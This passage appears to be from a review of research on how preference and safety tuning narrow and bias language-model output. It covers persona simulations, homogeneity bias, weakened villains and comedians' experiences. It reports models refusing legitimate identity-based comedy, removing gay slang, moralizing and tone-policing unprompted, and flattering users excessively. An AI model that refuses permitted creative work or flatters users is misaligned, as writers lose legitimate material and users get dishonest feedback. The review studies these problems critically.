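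Unlike people, the models varied no more in their answers about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that preference tuning may particularly target political topics, but they did not test this. Two simulated people disagreed about a comparison at least as often as two real people did, but the simulated answers seldom formed distinct clusters, so much of the disagreement was noise. Random and shuffled sentences also increased variety more than the personas did, which suggests that the models were not basing their answers on the people described.

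The pairs differ in how well they isolate preference tuning. Starling was made by further training its partner, Openchat, although Openchat had already had some reinforcement learning. The two Zephyr models share only a base model with their partners, which other companies fine-tuned. Llama 2 Chat's partner was an untuned base model. The researchers dropped the untuned Llama from both tasks, and another model, Tulu, from the colour task, because they gave too many invalid answers. The colour result therefore rests mainly on pairs that also differed in other ways, and no pair isolates the effect of fairness data.

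Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) also found mixed effects from tuning in a larger comparison, *SimBench*, in which 45 models predicted how groups of people had divided on questions from 20 datasets. Instruction tuning improved predictions for questions on which most people agreed and worsened them for questions that split people. The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, which makes models better at following instructions but also concentrates their answers. Their comparison covers instruction tuning as a whole.

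Tuned models also predicted human answers better when the researchers asked them for percentages than when the researchers read the models' probabilities for each answer. A tuned model may therefore be able to report that a group splits 60 to 40 even if nearly all the people it simulates give the majority's answer. In that case, the range of answers the model gives by default has narrowed, but a user can still ask it to estimate the split.

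### Homogeneity bias

Homogeneity bias is the tendency to describe some groups more uniformly than others. Psychologists first studied it in people, who tend to see members of low-status groups as more alike than members of high-status ones. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested ChatGPT for the same bias, using the July 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

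The researchers requested 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women in 13 formats, including biographies, funny stories and horror stories. They collected 500 texts for each combination of group and format, or 52,000 in total. They then measured the embedding similarity of every pair of texts that came from the same prompt.

Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about white Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more alike than texts about men, and among white Americans gender made no difference. Six other ways of calculating similarity led to the same conclusions about race and gender.

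The most similar pair of stories about African American men shows what the score detects. In both, a man in "a world divided by prejudice" overcomes stereotypes through his compassion and inspires others to do the same. A test for hostile language would flag neither story. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) classifies homogeneity bias as one of the subtle biases that can remain when a model does well on tests for open prejudice.

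Lee and colleagues tested one finished model, so their results cannot show whether training created the bias. In Olmo 3, though, post-training added more variety to stories about men than to stories about women, so post-training can affect groups unequally.

A model can also understate how much people differ within every group it simulates. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 people. The models answered as members of 16 groups, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of real members, including when they answered as white men.

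Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, one of the four models, was trained on data that left out moralizing answers. It also flattened the groups, so safety training cannot be the only cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the standard training objective, which they think rewards a model for giving the most likely answer. This conflicts with the mathematics of SFT, where the loss is lowest when a model reproduces the full spread of its training examples.

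### When uniformity is a stereotype

A model stereotypes a group when it gives simulated members the same trait because of their group, even though real members differ in that trait. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models in Wang and colleagues' study often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Human participants gave more varied accounts. One, for example, identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they". Reflecting these differences would make a model both fairer and more varied.

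Some uniformity has nothing to do with stereotypes. If a model ends every story with a lesson about friendship, whoever the characters are, its range is narrow but it hasn't singled out a group. The registered nurses in its stories may all have nursing licences because real ones do. Wang and colleagues accept that reducing a subject to a few answers can be useful, but they see harm when a model stands in for members of a group, especially one that others have long portrayed as all the same.

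Varied answers can still portray a group unfairly. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. A model could write a hundred different answers that all reduce a person's political opinion to their disability. Researchers therefore need to examine how similar the texts are, identify what they have in common, and compare them with what members of the group write.

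### Better cultural fit through stereotyping

A model can become more accurate about people on average by treating each one as a typical member of a group. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, with details such as age, education and occupation. Each model then answered 55 of the survey's questions in the role of each respondent.

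The researchers measured fit as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. In five of the seven models, fit was 0.03 to 0.27 higher with a profile than without one. They also calculated how often the model's answers were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's real answers were. Another human respondent from the same group would be closer about 50% of the time. The five models whose fit improved were closer for 55% to 83% of people.

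Some of this is what good guessing would produce when the model has only a profile to go on. A model that gave everyone the exact centre of their group would score 100% on this measure. That may be acceptable when an assistant is guessing one user's preferences, but a simulated population built this way would have no dissenters. Accuracy doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because profiles made a small Qwen model less accurate and it still moved 69% of people towards the centre.

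Zhong and colleagues then replaced the profiles with conversations that gradually revealed the same kind of information. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% to 32%, but its fit also declined, from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.57, so some of its answers may have moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person. The experiment varied the prompts given to finished models, so it can't show that training for cultural fit causes stereotyping.

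Other recent tests of finished models found similar uniformity. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) studied simulated American partisans and found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it does among real people. The models exaggerated the gap between Democrats and Republicans and understated disagreement within each party.

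Simulated people may vary too little within groups, and the differences between groups may also be wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answer policy questions as 640 Korean citizens. Two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real respondents. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured a policy more than another, the simulation matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. Giving the model longer personal descriptions instead of basic demographic details did not bring the simulated opinions closer to the real ones.

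### Autistic and non-autistic personas

Models can lose a group's way of writing as well as its range of opinions, as the detoxified models did with African American English. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 2,120 sentences from Reddit discussions related to autism. The models rewrote each sentence once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a non-autistic person addressing other non-autistic people. The prompts were otherwise the same.

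Rizvi and colleagues compared 13,274 pairs of rewrites from seven models, each pair containing one rewrite for an autistic persona and one for a non-autistic persona. The non-autistic versions kept slightly more of the original words, a difference of 0.019 on a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. Both versions preserved the meaning equally well. The researchers also report that most models wrote nearly the same text for both personas, with an average embedding similarity of 0.66.

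That average is poor evidence that the personas had the same voice. The highest similarity, 0.991, came from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that the researchers had excluded from the main comparison because it can produce only two tokens. Mistral NeMo, at 0.859, often wrote only the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic persona. Two other models described the task instead of doing it. The prompts also included an instruction to save the results in a spreadsheet, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate its effects from those of training.

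Rizvi and colleagues claim that the distortion "scales with alignment intensity". Their experiment cannot establish this, because they compared finished models that differed in size, design and sampling settings, and did not vary the amount of safety training in any of them. The results for Dolphin Mistral, a model marketed as uncensored, also complicate the claim. It was the only model whose two personas differed clearly in content, but they differed because it invented stereotyped material instead of rewriting the sentences. To test the claim, researchers would need to give copies of one model different amounts of safety training and ask autistic readers to judge the rewrites.

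### Gender-diverse people at different training stages

In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the same models with different training. For two sizes each of Llama and Pythia, an open family of research models, they tested the base model and versions trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), or SFT followed by DPO. The models continued openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier judged whether each continuation showed negative regard for the person.

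The table gives the percentage of continuations about transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people that were negative, minus the same percentage for people described simply as men or women.

| Model | Base | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
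| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO applied directly to the base model clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, left it about the same in Llama 7B and widened it in Llama 13B. When DPO followed SFT, the final gap was wider than the base model's in every model except Pythia 2.8B, where it was unchanged. The effect of DPO can therefore depend on whether SFT comes first. The researchers did not test DPO followed by SFT.

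Ovalle and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain this. DPO includes rejected answers, which can teach a model what separates an appropriate refusal from a harmful reply. SFT on the same data uses only the preferred answers, some of which may contain stigmatizing material. The models might learn to repeat that material, and DPO might then reinforce this behavior. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the data. The data were meant to make models both helpful and harmless, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two aims.

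A second test paired stigmatizing sentences, such as one calling transgender people unfit for professional work, with the same sentences about men, women or other groups defined by binary gender. The researchers checked which version gained more probability from DPO. In seven of the eight DPO models, the version about gender-diverse people gained more in significantly more than half of the pairs. The share reached 92% in the Llama 13B model that had SFT before DPO.

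These tests measure hostility and stigma rather than variety, but some continuations suggest a stock plot. Given an opening about an "out and proud" bigender person, the base Llama 13B wrote that transitioning was slow but important. After DPO, the model wrote that the person was "living a lie" and afraid of being fired. The most common themes among continuations that changed from neutral to strongly negative were social rejection, hardship and sexual situations.

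The researchers chose those continuations because they had become negative, so the selection cannot show that stories about gender-diverse people became more alike overall. The classifier may also count a sympathetic account of discrimination as negative. A direct test could count the different jobs, relationships and plots that each of the same 16 models gives to gender-diverse characters and to other men and women.

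## Villains and comedy written by safety-tuned models

Safety training teaches models to avoid most deceit, cruelty and insults in their own voice, and it could also weaken the villains and jokes they write for other people. A story may need a character who lies, bullies or kills, and a comedian may joke about their own community in words that would be insulting from an outsider.

### Four moral levels

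Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well finished models play characters from published fiction. They sorted the characters into four levels:

1. moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*;
2. flawed but good people, who mean well but may use questionable methods;
3. egoists, who manipulate others for their own benefit without necessarily wishing them harm;
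4. villains, who set out to hurt people, such as the sadistic young king Joffrey Baratheon.

The test used 200 characters from each level. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and described the character and the scene. Language models acting as judges then listed everything in the resulting dialogue that didn't fit the character and rated the severity of each lapse from 1 to 5. The score was:

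fidelity = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severity ratings, M is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. A character with six turns and one lapse of severity 4 scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9, or 3.5. A second lapse of the same severity would lower the score to 1.5.

Average fidelity was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had trouble with selfish characters and only slightly more with malicious ones. Part of the gap could come from how much each kind of character speaks, because the length bonus adds 0.6 points for four extra turns, about the same as the whole difference between paragons and villains.

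The models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative fairy queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which the king shoves the queen. Both versions are hostile, but Claude's lacks the cunning that defines the two characters.

### Safety training or a harder part?

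Yi and colleagues blame safety training, partly because the models played negative traits worst. Those traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains' traits, Yi and colleagues highlight hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52), which conflict with the honesty and helpfulness developers train for.

Loyalty doesn't fit this explanation, because developers have no reason to train a model out of portraying it. Yet its penalty was 3.43 among paragons and 3.74 among villains, both higher than the 3.33 for cruelty among villains. Loyalty may simply be hard to convey in a short scene, and so may deceit, which requires a character to say one thing while the reader senses another.

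The ranking of models is also weak evidence. GLM-4.6 played villains best (2.96), followed by DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning (2.82) and Kimi K2 (2.79). Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18 entries, despite being near the top of a popular chatbot ranking. Yi and colleagues conclude that strongly safety-trained models are affected most, but they did not measure how much safety training any model had. With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.1's fidelity fell by 0.75 points between paragons and villains, similar to the drops for Grok 4 Fast (0.72) and Qwen3-Max (0.71).

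The study found that these assistants play villains less faithfully, but it included no base models, so it can't show why. Villains made up only 2.6% of the 54,591 portrayals from which the test was drawn, so models may also have fewer examples of villains to learn from.

### The same model before and after DPO

Comparing training stages gives better evidence about the cause. For *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had models act out scenes with three characters each. They counted a scene as immoral if at least two of its characters were. All five models did worse on immoral scenes.

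For Olmo 3.1 32B, they also compared checkpoints. The table gives GPT-4o's scores for fidelity to the characters' profiles.

| Checkpoint | Moral scenes | Immoral scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.4 |
| After DPO | 16.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 15.2 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

After SFT, the gap in fidelity between moral and immoral scenes was not statistically significant. DPO then cut fidelity in immoral scenes by almost half and slightly raised it in moral ones. The villains were no harder to play after DPO than before, so difficulty alone can't explain the drop. Jun and colleagues accept that difficulty may explain some of the gap that existed before DPO.

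This result links the loss to preference tuning in one model, but not to safety or fairness data. If Olmo 3.1's DPO pairs mostly rewarded general competence, as Olmo 3's did, helpfulness tuning could have weakened its portrayal of villains. Deceit and selfishness have little to do with how a model treats social groups, so a fairness intervention is not an obvious cause.

The researchers also rewrote moral characters as immoral ones. This lowered Qwen3-235B's average score, which covers story quality as well as fidelity, from 38.1 to 15.9. But characters who were immoral from the start scored 29.7, so immorality can't account for the whole drop. Some of the rewritten profiles may no longer have described a coherent person.

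### Recovering the villains

Jun and colleagues recovered much of the lost fidelity without retraining. Their method runs the model twice for each word, once with the character's full profile and once with a version that leaves out the immoral parts. If z is the logarithm of a word's probability, the adjusted score is:

z_adjusted = z_full + α (z_full − z_clean)

If a word has a 2% probability under the full profile and 1% under the clean one, setting α to 1 gives it a score of 4%. The program then rescales all the scores to add up to one. This method favours words that the immoral details make more likely.

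Fidelity in immoral scenes rose from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. The models had therefore kept much of the ability to play these characters, but a user could not easily bring it out with a prompt. Instructing Qwen to stay in character raised its average score in immoral scenes only from 18.9 to 19.7, compared with 22.6 for the researchers' method.

Human raters also preferred the adjusted villains, though by a smaller margin. The average rating rose from 2.69 to 3.25 out of 5 for Qwen and from 3.39 to 3.47 for Mistral. Only one person rated each sample.

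In the recovered text, Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, flagged 0.69% of immoral characters' lines for Qwen, up from 0.30%, and 0.50% for Mistral, up from 0.22%. More than 99% of the lines still passed, so ordinary generation had suppressed a lot of legitimate villainy and very little harmful text. Llama Guard 4 classified each line separately, with the earlier dialogue as context, so it could have missed a character who gradually makes cruelty seem normal over a long conversation.

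### Comedians and early chatbots

Comedians complained about sanitized output soon after chatbots became popular. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues held three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online later. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and talked in groups.

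The comedians asked the tools for first drafts, scene structures, translations and jokes, including sexual, dark and offensive material. Many found them useful for structure but not for humour. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The tools scored an average of 54.6 out of 100 on a standard index of support for creative work, where 50 is mediocre.

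Several complaints concerned minority perspectives:

- A woman asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion instead.
- Another participant pointed out that the model had readily written a monologue from the perspective of a white man.
- A third said that the model removed gay language to make a text more acceptable.
- A fourth had to find other ways to say "white supremacy" and "terrorist", and thought that such limits would affect people of colour most.

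An Asian comedian's monologue about Asian women is legitimate material, and so is a gay comedian's own slang. If a model refuses these but writes a white man's monologue, its output is both narrower and less fair. Refusals of dark material are harder to judge. One participant said the model stopped helping, apparently because it treated the jokes as a sign of suicidal intent. The comedian lost legitimate material, but the same caution could protect another user.

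Interviews like these can reveal losses that researchers might not think to measure, and why they matter to a writer, but not how often such refusals happen. Mirowski and colleagues recruited people at the festival and through their own network, expected complaints about censorship and blandness, and asked about moderation directly. The two monologue requests also weren't a controlled comparison, since one was about a group and the other was for a person's perspective. Audits of identity-triggered refusals make the complaint more credible, but the workshops can't separate the effects of fairness training from those of other safety tuning or filters outside the model.

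Safety measures may also have had little to do with the bland jokes. The comedians noted that a model has no personal experience to draw on and no information about its audience. Some blamed training data with too few Black or Indian writers. Removing the safety filters would fix none of these problems.

### Softened dialogue and unwanted morals

A model co-writing a story can narrow it without refusing to write it. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (April 2026), Li, Qu and Chang looked for tone policing, which softens strong emotion or rough language, and moralizing, which adds an ethical lesson nobody requested. They held 24 writing sessions with Gemini 3 Flash, covering six topics in each of four forms (folktales, poems, children's books and novels). Three topics were sensitive, such as a serial killer, and three were harmless, such as making breakfast.

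In every session, the researchers tested for tone policing by asking the model to rewrite a character's dialogue in slang. They tested for moralizing by telling it that the hero should realize that lying was the only way to save the day. The three researchers judged by majority vote that tone policing occurred in five sessions (20.8%), three of them about folktales, and moralizing in six (25%).

The model moralized less often on sensitive topics (one case in 12, or 8%) than on harmless ones (five in 12, or 42%). If safety training made models moralize about dark subjects, one would expect the opposite. Li and colleagues suggest that the model was more cautious and brief on sensitive topics, which left less room for commentary. The sample is too small to be sure of the pattern, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time.

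Slang and heroes who lie for good reasons are harmless in an ordinary novel, so softening them removes legitimate options. In a children's book or folktale, though, a moral may be part of the form. The researchers tested one finished model and judged its answers themselves, so they can't show that safety training caused either habit. The model also flattered users much more often than it corrected them. It agreed or praised excessively in 22 of the 24 sessions, including when the user described brushing their teeth with soda as creative.

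### Developers' rules for fiction

Developers now treat some of these habits as mistakes in their written rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues list refusing to engage with fiction, moralizing unprompted and quietly giving a watered-down answer among the behaviours Claude should avoid. A company that builds a product on Claude can ask for depictions of violence in fiction. But Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to avoid "highly discriminatory jokes" and playing a controversial figure in a hurtful way that would embarrass Anthropic. The second restriction partly protects Anthropic's reputation, so it could exclude satire that harms nobody.

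In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to take creative risks and avoid predictable ideas. The rules bar erotica and extreme gore by default but allow them in artistic and other suitable contexts. A model may also mock a user who asks for it, as long as the jokes avoid protected characteristics such as race or religion. One approved example makes fun of a professor for being short and balding.

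The rule on hateful content is stricter. It bars slurs and demeaning language about protected groups, except when depicted in critical, analytical or educational contexts. It does not mention fiction. A novelist writing about segregation may need a sheriff whose speech is openly racist, and it is unclear whether that scene would count as critical. The rule also has no explicit exception for comedians who reclaim insults about their own group.

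OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. These texts set out what developers intend, which a model might not follow.

*RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether models keep to an assigned role, sets a similar limit for a villain in a game. The character must stay threatening and contemptuous, but must not express hatred that resembles attacks on real groups. If the player says the safeword "lantern", the character must calm the situation at once. Leaving out real-world bigotry takes little away from a fantasy game, but it would remove part of the subject of the novel about segregation.

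Jokes about identity are harder to classify because the same words can be self-mockery or abuse, depending on who performs them and for whom, which a model usually can't verify. Mirowski and colleagues propose that communities of comedians and audiences agree on their own norms and adapt models to them, and one participant wanted performers to control the filters. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers stereotypes of majority groups, so the white man's monologue would get the same scrutiny as the Asian woman's. That would treat the two comedians more fairly, but it would not by itself give the Asian comedian the monologue she asked for.
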